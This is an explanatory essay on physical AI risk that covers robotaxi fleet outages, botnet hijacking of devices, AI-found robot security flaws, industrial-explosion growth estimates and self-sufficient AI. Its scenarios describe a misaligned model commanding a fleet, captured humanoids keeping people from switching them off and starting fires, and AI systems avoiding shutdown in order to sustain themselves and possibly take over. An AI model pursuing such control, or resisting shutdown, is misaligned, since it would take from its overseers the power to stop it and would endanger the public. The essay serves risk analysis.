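Robotaxi companies use shared AI models across their fleets. Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) reports that Baidu trains its robotaxis with a single model that simulates roads. A misaligned model that ran a fleet would not have to hack the vehicles, because it would already control them, and its copies could act in the same way without communicating. However, a model that only drives cannot plan anything beyond driving. The risk depends on companies putting much more general AI in charge of their machines, as some humanoid makers are starting to do.

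So far, machines in a fleet have failed together but have not acted on a shared plan. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human helper. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

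The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes the figure as nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, which is more plausible because one car can stop several times and Waymo had only about 2,500 cars nationwide. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo's cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Some robotaxis blocked each other, according to Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society.

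Waymo's cars have had trouble with other unusual events since then. Some ran out of charge in San Francisco over the Fourth of July and blocked traffic, according to Popa (2026) in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company paused its service there in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets.

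Baidu had a similar failure in Wuhan on March 31, 2026. AP (2026) reported that more than 100 robotaxis stopped, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions but no injuries. It put Baidu's Wuhan fleet at over 1,000 cars, so the failure may have stopped only about a tenth of them. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says the cars had lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped where they were, as Baidu had programmed them to do. Some passengers waited almost two hours for rescue. Baidu had not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).

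These two failures prompted opposite responses. Waymo can now send instructions to its whole fleet during an outage, so that each car doesn't need a human helper. A draft Chinese standard would require every car to cope safely by itself when it loses its connection. Waymo's solution makes its control center more valuable to an attacker. The Chinese standard would leave less for an attacker to capture in one place, but police might no longer be able to stop a hijacked car by cutting its connection.

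### Break-ins

An outsider needs a security flaw to take over a device and a way to send it commands afterward. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets that had hijacked more than 3 million devices, mostly video recorders, web cameras and Wi-Fi routers, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets*. The botnets' operators sold denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding, and some attacks reached about 30 terabits per second. Security Affairs' *Global law enforcement operation targets AISURU, Kimwolf, JackSkid botnet operators* adds that traffic from customers' infected devices seriously disrupted broadband providers and damaged some of the providers' routers.

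A hijacked device may be most useful to an AI system for its internet address. An agent that sends its traffic through thousands of homes looks like thousands of ordinary households, so banks and websites have more trouble recognizing and blocking it. SecurityBrief Asia's *Google disrupts IPIDEA's global hijacked device network* (2026) describes such a network, which included smartphones and hid the activity of hundreds of attacker groups. A phone also holds its owner's messages and is often used to approve bank payments, so an intruder who can control more than its internet connection could impersonate the owner.

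Researchers have found similar weaknesses in machines that move. In January 2025, Sam Curry and Shubham Shah described a flaw, since fixed, that let them track, unlock and start Subaru cars remotely, though not steer them. *Cybersecurity AI: Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era* (2026) reports that an AI tool found 38 flaws in three consumer robots, 30 of them serious. The tool could have sent commands to all 267 connected lawnmowers made by Hookii. The fleet is tiny, but the test shows that an AI system can do much of the work of finding such flaws. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools to help with real cyberattacks.

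Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI: Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors*, found that several of Unitree's humanoid and four-legged robots shared a flaw that gave full control to anyone within Bluetooth range. An attacker would have to get near each robot, or infect one that then infected its neighbors, so the flaw is more dangerous in a warehouse of robots than in scattered homes. Mayoral-Vilches works for a robot security company, which has an interest in finding such problems. Even so, the paper calls the security of Unitree's G1 humanoid the most mature its authors had seen in a commercial robot, which implies that the others they had seen were less secure.

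Attackers usually lose control of hijacked devices when somebody finds the controller. The authorities seized internet domains and servers that the four botnets used to send orders, and a hijacked camera that receives no orders does little harm. But the devices often stay infected, and Bonggolto (2026), in *Google takes down a massive Android TV botnet*, warned that the TV boxes remained dangerous after Google cut them off from their controller.

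### Cameras and microphones

An AI system could use devices to gather information without moving them. Household robots need cameras to find their way, and many phones, cars and doorbells also have cameras and microphones. With access to the recordings, an AI system could learn when a building is empty, who works there and which secrets it might use to pressure someone into cooperating.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1 sent data about its battery, joints and software to outside servers every 300 seconds without telling its user. The robot also carries cameras and microphones, but the researchers could not confirm that sound or pictures went to those servers. In a clearer case of spying, South Korean police announced in late 2025 that they had arrested four people over the hacking of about 120,000 cameras in homes and businesses. Some of the suspects had sold sexual footage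 from the cameras.

That many cameras record 2.88 million hours of video a day. Watching it all would take 360,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Human spies therefore have to choose whom to watch, but an AI system with enough computing power could search everything. This is probably where AI would add most to what criminals can already do with household devices. Still, having information about people doesn't force them to obey. A blackmailed employee can go to the police, and an owner can cover a camera with tape.

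### Devices that people want to keep on

Owners can end most of this control by switching off their robots and devices, unless they would lose too much by doing so. An AI system would only have to be useful and avoid frightening anyone to benefit from their reluctance. People would tolerate small failures and hesitate to act after larger ones, which would give the system more time.

The TV boxes are a minor example. Krebs on Security notes that similar boxes attract buyers by offering hundreds of pirated pay-TV services for a one-time fee, so an owner who throws one out loses cheap television. In Wuhan, Baidu suspended its robotaxi service the day after the failure, for about four months. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China also stopped authorizing robotaxis for several months. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) reported in June that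 residents were calling for the cars to return, though they had other ways to get around. A four-month suspension would be much harder on residents of a city whose human taxi drivers had all found other jobs.

### How far the known cases went

Outcomes fall into four grades. A nuisance costs people money or annoys them but doesn't stop anything important. Disruption interrupts a service that many people depend on. Coercion uses a threat to make people do something they would otherwise refuse. Lasting control means nobody can take the devices back in time to matter. Barrett and colleagues quote a similar standard for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

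| Case | Highest grade reached | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Videostrong's TV boxes | Nuisance | Google took legal action against the control servers |
| Four botnets, March 2026 | Disruption, with some coercion | Authorities in three countries acted together |
| Waymo in San Francisco, December 2025 | Disruption | Waymo paused its service, and people retrieved stranded cars |
| Baidu in Wuhan, March 2026 | Disruption | Baidu suspended its service |

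The coercion was small in scale. Some attackers demanded money to stop flooding a victim with traffic, and some victims lost tens of thousands of dollars. The robot flaws aren't in the table because researchers found them and only demonstrated what an attacker could do. No case came close to lasting control or involved an AI system pursuing a goal of its own.

The known cases give some grounds for worry, since one company or a small gang was able to command millions of devices without most owners noticing. The robotaxis caused disruption without anyone intending it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen cars could also block roads during an earthquake or a fire, and an attacker could choose such a moment. Hijacking may also be harder to stop than these cases suggest. The botnet operators were mostly after money, so they had reason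 to keep the devices working and avoid provoking governments, but a controller that wanted to do damage would not.

These cases can be read as less worrying because the hijacked devices could do almost no physical work. Three million cameras and routers can flood a network with traffic, but they can't move objects. People also regained control every time, because somebody else had power over the attacker. Even when the devices' maker was the culprit, Google could cut ties with it and go to court. The cases are good evidence about today's devices and criminals, but much weaker evidence about robots with hands or a capable AI system inside a company that nobody else has power over.

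### If someone captured 10,000 humanoids

AgiBot and Unitree have probably each sold at least 10,000 humanoids. If a hostile controller took over 10,000 from one maker, and 60% were switched on with an average of 90 minutes of charge left, it would have 6,000 robots and 9,000 robot-hours before they needed to recharge. If each customer kept five at a single site, the robots would be spread over 2,000 sites, with three active at a typical one.

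If each robot weighs 40 kilograms and can lift five, three of them could carry a 15-kilogram box or block a corridor, but an adult could drag them aside once they had lost power. Robotaxis would make much better roadblocks because they weigh about two tons and are already on the road.

Most owners could react quickly. If people are near 70% of the robots and switch them off within ten minutes, while the rest run until their batteries are empty, the average robot works for 34 minutes. Together, the 6,000 robots then work for 3,400 hours. At half a human's speed, they do 1,700 hours of human work, which is about one day's work for 210 people, spread over 2,000 places.

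The damage robots do need not be proportional to the work they do. If one active robot in 100 caused a serious fire, there would be 60 fires, compared with about 900 home fires in the United States on an ordinary day. The attack would be a disaster for the people affected by the fires and a nuisance for most other owners. It could cause disruption if many of the robots were in one important factory or port.

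### If there were 10 million

Now suppose the maker has sold 10 million humanoids with much better software. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps each earlier change.

| Assumption | Human-hours of work before the robots stop |
|---|---|
| 10,000 robots, as above | 1,700 |
| 10 million robots | 1.7 million |
| They work at human speed | 3.4 million |
| They recharge themselves, so those at empty sites run for 12 hours | 22.3 million |
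| They keep people from switching them off for 12 hours | 72 million |

The last figure equals eight hours of work by 9 million people, about 70% of the American manufacturing workforce. The number of robots makes the largest difference, multiplying the work by 1,000, while the other three changes together multiply it by about 42. The number of robots alone would also be enough to cause serious disruption. If one in every 100 active robots started a fire, there would be 60,000 fires in an evening, about as many as American homes have in two months and more than any fire service could handle.

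The other changes matter more for how the attack ends. If the robots can't recharge themselves or resist, most of the attack is over in ten minutes and all of it in 90. If they can do both, owners need help from police or soldiers, and the controller has time to make demands, so coercion becomes realistic. Good onboard software would also let the robots continue after the authorities cut their internet connection. By the time robots have these abilities, hospitals and power companies might depend on them for daily work and hesitate to shut them down.

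Even 12 hours is far short of lasting control, which would require the controller to hold the charging sites, replace broken robots and defeat armed opponents day after day. The 10 million robots would also have to exist, and that is about 185 times as many humanoids as all makers combined shipped from the start of 2025 to September 2026.

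## How fast could robots and factories multiply if AI ran them?

Building 10 million humanoid robots would take many new factories, and a new factory needs workers as well as machines. The need for workers limits growth in nearly every industry. In a standard economic model, doubling the machinery without adding workers raises output by only about 32%. Doubling the workers too would double output, but human workers can't be manufactured and take about two decades to raise. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that this limit is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Most of the remaining fifth replaces worn-out machines and buildings.

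If robots and computer chips could do all the work, factories could produce their own workforce. Twice as many machines and robots would make twice as much, including more machines and robots, so production could keep doubling even if the human population didn't grow. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought call this rapid, compounding growth in physical production an industrial explosion. They imagine a network of factories that make parts for one another's machines and together reproduce the whole network, so no single robot has to build a copy of itself. Before that, they expect a stage in which AI directs human workers.

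The growth estimates assume that AI can do all the physical and mental work involved at a reasonable cost. Binder thinks current systems are not close to this, but expects that any AI able to do every remote job could also run a robot. Like Ajeya Cotra, Binder sees controlling robots as a bigger obstacle than their hardware, and points out that amputees have farmed and welded with simple hooks.

### A simple estimate

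Two formulas give a first estimate:

growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out each year

doubling time in years = 0.69 ÷ growth rate

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Davidson and Hadshar used 2022 figures for American manufacturing. Their note gives $2.6 billion of value added (the value of the factories' output minus the cost of the materials and services they bought) and $5.4 billion of physical capital, but they must have meant trillions. The official figures are $2.68 trillion of value added, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2024), and $5.46 trillion of fixed assets, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*. The error doesn't affect their result, which depends only on the ratio of value added to capital.

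Each dollar of capital therefore produced about 49 cents of output that year. If 8% of the capital wore out annually and all the output became new capital, the growth rate would be 0.49 − 0.08 = 0.41, and manufacturing would double in about 1.7 years. With the same machines and the same wear, but only a fifth of the output reinvested, the growth rate would be 0.018 and doubling would take 38 years.

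Davidson and Hadshar estimated a doubling time of about two years by dividing capital by yearly output. That calculation leaves out wear and the help that new machines give in making the next ones. They then shortened the estimate to roughly a year or less, partly because automated factories could run day and night. If the same machines worked twice as many hours, each dollar of capital would produce 98 cents a year, and the doubling time would fall to about nine months. They also guess that very capable AI could make factories reproduce themselves two to four times as fast, but this is much more speculative.

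The choice of industry is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Much of American manufacturing produces food, medicine and other goods that can't be used to make other goods. It also depends on mines, power stations and roads, which the $5.46 trillion doesn't include. But that figure includes software and research as well as machines and buildings, so it overstates the physical capital inside the factories.

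### Binder's calculation with 402 industries

Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, addresses these problems by tracking what industries buy from one another. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method, called input-output analysis, in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), explains the calculation, which has four steps:

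1. Start with the US government's tables for 2017, the latest at this level of detail. They record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into a dollar's worth of aluminum. (The technical version uses 398 of them.)
2. Add the machines and buildings that each industry needs, and how fast they wear out.
3. Replace the workers. Every job now requires computing, and every manual job also requires a robot. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and that a $425,000 server, including its share of the data center, replaces more than a hundred workers.
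4. Find the mix of industries in which all of them can grow at the same rate, as fast as possible, with all output reinvested. This is the Von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann.

An economy with two industries shows how the last step works. Suppose that nothing wears out, that a factory needs $1 of machines and 50 cents of steel to make $1 of new machines a year, and that a steel mill needs $2 of machines to make $1 of steel a year. To make $100 million of machines a year, the economy needs $100 million of machines in its factories and $50 million of steel, which takes another $100 million of machines in the mills. So $200 million of machines make $100 million of new ones each year, which means the growth rate is 0.5 and the economy doubles in about 1.4 years. With too few mills, the factories would run short of steel and growth would be slower.

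For hundreds of industries, the same condition is *x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*, where *x* lists each industry's output and *g* is the growth rate. For each unit of output, *A* gives the inputs used up, *D* the replacements for worn-out capital, and *K* the capital needed. A computer finds the largest *g* that satisfies this equation. With one industry, the equation reduces to the simple formula with everything reinvested.

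The table shows Binder's results when plants run around the clock, apart from normal maintenance. Each row keeps the assumptions above it.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 12 months |
| New buildings and equipment take time to come into use | 0.59 | 14 months |
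| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

In the essay, Binder summarizes this as doubling roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If people reinvested half the output, the economy and the goods and services they received would both double every 20 months. "Half" probably means half of what remains after replacing worn-out capital, since 20 months is about twice the 11 months in the second row.

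The calculation doesn't seem to depend on peculiarities of American industry, because Binder found similar growth rates for other rich countries. It is more sensitive to the cost of automation. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if plants keep their current hours, although the essay says that even such an increase would not slow growth significantly. This sensitivity matters because the computing cost depends on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude.

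Leontief's steel projection is also weaker support than it first appears, because he projected an ordinary economy five years ahead, while Binder describes one with a very different mix of industries. In Binder's scenario, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and primary metals, such as steel and aluminum, from 0.6% to 6.7%.

### Why robots wouldn't double every six weeks

A robot could pay for itself much faster than the economy could double. If a $30,000 robot works all 168 hours of the week and replaces labor that costs $30 an hour, it saves $5,040 a week and recovers its price in about six weeks.

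That assumes the robot works as fast as a person and never stops. At half a person's speed for 20 hours a day, it would save $300 a day and pay for itself in about 14 weeks, which is still very quick for an industrial machine. Timothy B. Lee's worry that robots wear out too fast would matter less at these prices, because a robot that worked nonstop at human speed and lasted only a year would save nearly nine times what it cost. These figures all assume the robot can do the job, which most humanoids can't yet.

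Davidson and Hadshar did a similar calculation for a more expensive robot, costing $100,000. American manual workers earn about $40,000 a year. They assume a robot could do six times as much work as the average worker, because it works day and night (a factor of three) and is twice as productive per hour. It would then produce $240,000 of value a year and pay for itself in five months.

But $100,000 is the cost of one more robot from an existing factory. That price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, which the owner may spread over ten years of production. For the number of robots to double in one year, their work also has to pay for new factories within that year, so the factory cost per robot is ten times as high.

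Suppose $30,000 of the robot's $100,000 cost pays for the factory. With a doubling time of 15 months, that part rises eightfold to $240,000, bringing the total cost to $310,000. A robot that produces $240,000 of value a year produces $300,000 in 15 months, so it roughly breaks even. If the entire $100,000 paid for the factory, the robot would break even at a doubling time of about two years.

Building quickly also costs extra. Companies usually take one to two years to build a factory, and doubling the number of robots in five months would require building them in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think both problems become manageable at a doubling time of around two years, so they raise their estimate from five months to between one and two years. Cheaper AI labor in robot production might lower the estimate to about a year, but they trust this method less than the one based on factory capital.

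### Starting from 60,000 robots a year

Even with fast doubling, it takes a long time to get from so few robots to large numbers. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoids for the third quarter of 2026, which implies production of about 60,000 a year. If production doubled every year, it would take about 11 years to reach 100 million a year. That year's production would add one humanoid for every 18 of today's manual workers.

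Robot production could grow faster at first. It is already nearly four times the 2025 level, because robot makers can buy motors, batteries and chips from much larger industries. If it kept quadrupling every year, it would pass 100 million robots a year in about five and a half years. That pace would be hard to sustain once robots used a large share of the world's motors.

In the transition model in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year after full automation and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. As a check, Binder cites the research group Epoch AI, which thought production of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 was plausible if demand surged. To reach even 5 million a year from 60,000 in four years, production would have to double every seven or eight months, faster than the 10 to 16 months Epoch found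 for established kinds of robots.

Total output would grow more slowly than robot production, because the economy starts with the wrong mix of industries. It has plenty of shops and houses but makes few machine tools. Binder uses energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything else needs energy. Production of machinery and metals could double within months, but energy production would take just over four years to double if plants kept their current hours. Energy is slower because power stations are expensive and the industry is already large. Tearing down existing buildings and machines for reuse would save a few months at most.

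If plants run around the clock, half of output is reinvested and new capital takes half a year to be ready, energy in the model takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. The first doubling would be about as fast as the doubling of American industrial production between 1939 and 1943. But the planner in the model always chooses the best investments. Real investors would build some of the wrong factories and might wait to see whether the robots worked.

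Starting small would not delay growth for long. In a simpler version of the model, people invest a fixed share of national income in an automated sector that then reinvests everything it produces. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of income, and in about 12 if they invest 0.1%. The delay is only about seven years because the automated sector doubles about once a year, and seven doublings make up for an investment 130 times smaller.

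Binder thinks an industrial explosion might even create factory jobs in the short run, because investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, which would make physical goods more expensive.

### Raw materials and energy

Growth this fast would use up the best ores, so miners would have to dig deeper and process more rock. But mining is only about 1% of output. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed twice as much capital for the same output, the growth rate would fall only from 0.788 to 0.786. If they needed 20 times as much, it would fall to 0.751. Binder expects them to need two to three times as much over the first several doublings, and manufacturers could also switch to cheaper materials.

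Oil is a much bigger problem, because building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the world's oil. If extracting oil and gas took ten times as much capital, the growth rate would fall to 0.41. Coal is plentiful, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate.

Binder's alternative is to run the economy on electricity from solar panels or nuclear plants. At projected 2030 costs, the growth rate would be 0.45 per year for solar panels with four hours of battery storage and 0.50 for nuclear power, so the economy would double in about a year and a half. At today's costs, doubling would take closer to two years. The solar figure is probably too optimistic, because four hours of storage won't keep a factory running all night. Adding more batteries would slow growth but probably wouldn't stop it.

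### Construction delays and redesigned factories

A steel beam adds nothing to output while it sits in an unfinished factory, and such delays slow a fast-growing economy proportionally more than a slow-growing one. Suppose capital would grow at an annual rate *a* if it could be used immediately, but it takes *L* years to come into use. The actual growth rate *g* then satisfies *g* = *a* × *e*^(−*gL*). With *a* = 0.8, a one-year delay lengthens the doubling time from about 10 months to 17. With *a* = 2, the same delay makes the doubling time more than twice as long, increasing it from about four months to 10.

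Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Because materials arrive gradually during construction, they wait on average only about half that time before the factory is finished. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the economy can double in about 18 months even if the average wait is six months for equipment and two years for buildings (equivalent to four years of construction).

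Given the long waits for large electrical transformers, these delays may be optimistic. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder replies that most of the wait is time spent in order queues and that making the equipment takes much less time. This is a reasonable answer for an economy that has already expanded its transformer factories, but the queues might get longer during the first few years. Chip factories could be another bottleneck, since they are slow to build and depend on machines from very few suppliers.

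Redesigning production could speed up growth. Factories without people would not need offices, staff lunches or vehicles with driver's cabs. They could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because durability matters less in a fast-growing economy. An economy that doubles every year grows more than a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine that lasts that long would produce most of its output when the economy is so large that the output adds little.

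Old production methods might also become useful again. A steel mill in 1947 used more workers and less machinery per ton of steel than a modern mill, which would be an advantage if robot workers were cheap. Combining such changes, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months without any new technology. This estimate is less certain than the one-year estimate. Binder calls this part of the series "a grab bag of different effects", and some of them rest on guesses about how cheaply engineers could build short-lived machines.

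### Could regulation stop it?

Governments could ban automated factories or limit their number. Binder accepts that regulation would slow growth but doubts that it would stop growth, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than one that didn't. Suppose two countries start out equal and could each grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 per year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first produces more than twice as much as the second after two years. Countries already differ over whether to allow technologies that some consider dangerous. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while China kept building new ones.

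*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder, says that yearly doubling would be possible even under heavy regulation. This is plausible if "heavy regulation" means rules like today's, because the 2017 data come from an economy that already had safety and environmental laws. It doesn't show that growth would survive a ban. Binder also argues that somebody could build an automated economy almost anywhere, but this seems less true at the start. Two Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoid robots, and a few firms make nearly all of the most advanced chips, so a handful of governments could probably delay the first doublings if they agreed to.

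Demand could also run out, but there is room for at least three doublings first, since bringing everyone up to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. After that, growth might depend on rivalry between countries or companies. Binder treats slow adoption as a delay of a few years, which is small compared with the uncertainty about when AI will be able to do all the work.

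### Tasks that resist automation and economists' lower forecasts

An industrial explosion could stall if robots could do almost every task but not all of them. Binder replies that people could move into the remaining jobs. If only one task in 20 still needed humans, everyone who had worked on the other 19 could switch to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That growth would take a little over four doublings, and Binder expects AI to learn the last tasks by then.

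This works only if people can change jobs easily. Suppose the remaining task is repairing the machines that make chips, and only a fifth of the displaced workers can learn it. The workforce for that task would grow from 5% of all workers to 24%, limiting production growth to less than fivefold. AI instruction might help more people qualify, but a single essential task with very few suitable workers would still hold up the rest.

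The economists Jones and Tonetti are much more cautious. They found that machines' productivity at a given task has historically grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, so the economy gains when machines take over more tasks. But their model has "weak links", tasks whose output the economy can't easily replace with more of something else. A car factory with 100 times as many doors but no more engines can't make any more cars. Growth in their model accelerates, but very slowly, because people still do some essential tasks and improve slowly at them.

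Binder replies that most human services don't matter for physical growth. An economy without robot babysitters or lawyers could still double its steel production every year. The weak links that could prevent this are in construction, mining, machining and other work needed to make more machines. If robots can do all of that work, Jones and Tonetti's result doesn't rule out an industrial explosion. If people still have to do even a small part of it, growth could slow sharply after the first few doublings.

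Other economists' forecasts are lower still. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over ten years. Binder objects that this estimate essentially assumes AI will not improve beyond its 2023 abilities. In Binder's own model, energy production quadruples less than seven years after AI becomes able to do all the work. Binder measures energy production rather than GDP because GDP counts goods and services at their prices, and machine-made goods would become extremely cheap. Steel output could therefore grow tenfold while GDP grew much less.

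Binder concedes that the economists may be right to predict slow growth, but calls their prediction a claim about technology, namely that full automation won't happen. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, concludes that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Input-output tables can't settle the likelihood, because they record what industries bought in 2017, not which jobs a robot will be able to do.

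## Could AI systems keep running without people?

No AI system today could run for long without the people who maintain it. A running model needs a working computer, which needs electricity, cooling and eventually new parts. Those parts come from chip factories, which depend on other factories and on mines. If people disappeared, some of these systems would fail within hours, while losing others might not affect a running model for years.

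### From the data center to the mine

Electricity would probably fail first. Una, an engineer who had spent months in power plant control rooms, considered this in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, written soon after the North American blackout of 2003. Una guessed that if the staff suddenly left, blackouts would begin within 4 to 6 hours and most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours. Individual plants could last longer, especially if a small crew had time to prepare.

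| Type of plant | If the staff suddenly left | If a small crew had time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | 45 to 60 days, or six months at reduced output |
| Natural gas | 1 to 3 days, until the pipelines lost pressure | As long as people maintained the wells and pipelines |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Perhaps a year or more, until it needed new fuel |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part wore out |

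The grid fails sooner than the power plants because supply and demand have to match at every moment. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes a storm in February 2021 when Texas grid operators were on duty but could not disconnect customers fast enough. The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, dropped below 59.4 and stayed there for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine, many more power plants could have disconnected automatically.

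Una's estimates date from when coal supplied half of American electricity. It now supplies about a sixth. Una also assumed that nobody would answer the alarms, which come every one to three hours in a typical coal plant. An AI system with access to the controls could answer many of them and cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid stable. It might then keep some plants going for months, as a small crew would, but without robots it couldn't clear a fallen tree from a power line.

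Diesel backup power wouldn't help for long. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) reports that emergency diesel generators fail 40% of the time and that most would last no more than a day or two unattended. It suggests that an automated local grid with solar panels and batteries could run for days, weeks or possibly years. A few AI systems beside a dam or a solar farm might therefore keep running long after the main grid failed.

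If the power stayed on but nobody made repairs, the computers would fail gradually. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 Nvidia chips. Faults in the chips or their memory caused about half of them. If each of these faults had permanently destroyed one chip, about 8% of the chips would be lost each year, and half would be gone after eight years. This is only a rough guide, because a restart fixes some faults, while a broken cooling pump could stop a whole building in minutes. Microsoft Research says data center repairs can take technicians from hours to days. A warehouse of spare servers would postpone the shortage only if somebody could install them.

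Replacing the chips is much harder. Samsung's chip factory in Austin lost power in the Texas storm and took more than a month to return to normal, even though its staff were available. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, specifies even the shape of its light bulbs to keep particles off the silicon. According to the Society for Linguistic Anthropology's *Pay No Attention to Those Engineers Behind the Curtain* (2025), TSMC also depends on diamond saws from Japan, sand from Brazil and North Carolina, and Dutch machines that print circuits with light. The most advanced of these machines each have more than 100,000 parts. Globaia, which maps the physical supply chain of AI, lists 109 stages in 15 countries and counts 32 chokepoints, where one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

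Most mines and machine tool factories would stop as soon as their workers left, but a running model might not be affected for years, until the existing chips and spare parts ran out. A power failure would affect it much sooner, and would also make everything else harder to repair. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* describes how a severe pandemic could leave too few staff to restart the power plants. Phones and fuel production would then fail, and nobody could deliver the parts needed to repair the grid. *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics* points out that in 1918 many towns had their own power supply, so an outage in one hardly affected its neighbors. Grids are now connected, and the jobs are so specialized that missing workers are hard to replace.

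### Self-sufficient AI

Self-sufficient AI would end AI systems' dependence on people, because it could maintain and copy itself even if every human died. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) counts both the AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them as part of it. Cotra thinks all of this might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten, by early 2036.

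To keep running without people, AI systems would first have to avoid being shut down. They could then start by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but eventually they would need to mine quartz, make new chips and build power plants. Over longer periods, they would have to find new materials as the old ones ran out and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

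Whether an AI system is self-sufficient also depends on what people have built. A system that knows how to maintain a power plant is not self-sufficient if no robot is there to do the work. Cotra expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their own operations within a couple of years of AI becoming capable of it. Some of them are trying to do so. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive called self-replicating data centers "within grasp" in October and described AI-controlled robots that would run chip factories, build turbines or solar panels, and construct the data centers.

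Current robots are far from able to do this. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) reports that Meta is testing robots that swap network cables, restart servers and reseat hardware. According to Techstrong IT, they need human supervision and can be slower than technicians. Meta is also testing an inventory robot for inspections, but it can't tell red indicator lights from green ones, according to tbreak. These tests support Cotra's view that companies want to automate the work, but they provide little evidence about how soon the last technician could leave.

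### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra later divided the path to full automation into three thresholds. An industry reaches adequacy when machines can produce something, however slowly, with no human help. Farming hasn't reached it, because without people tractors would stop and output would fall to zero. An industry reaches parity when losing the AI systems would slow it more than losing all the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached this point, since a human partner can only follow a strong program's advice or make its play worse.

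Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, chip factories, the companies that make equipment for those factories, and power plants. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and wouldn't be very surprised if it already had. Parity might follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She expects the resulting systems to learn physical skills from far less data than today's models need. AI production could then pass the same thresholds once companies had deployed AI widely enough and built enough robots for it to control.

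Adequacy in AI production is close to self-sufficiency but doesn't guarantee it. If 8% of chips fail each year and the automated factories can replace only 2%, the number of working chips still falls. The factories would also have to replace their own machines and the robots that repair them. Supremacy goes far beyond self-sufficiency, and Cotra thinks AI systems at that stage could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

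### Why Cotra and Lee disagree by decades

In their 2026 debate in Asterisk magazine, Cotra and Lee gave very different forecasts for self-sufficient AI. Lee gave it a less than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance of never arriving. His median forecast was 50 years.

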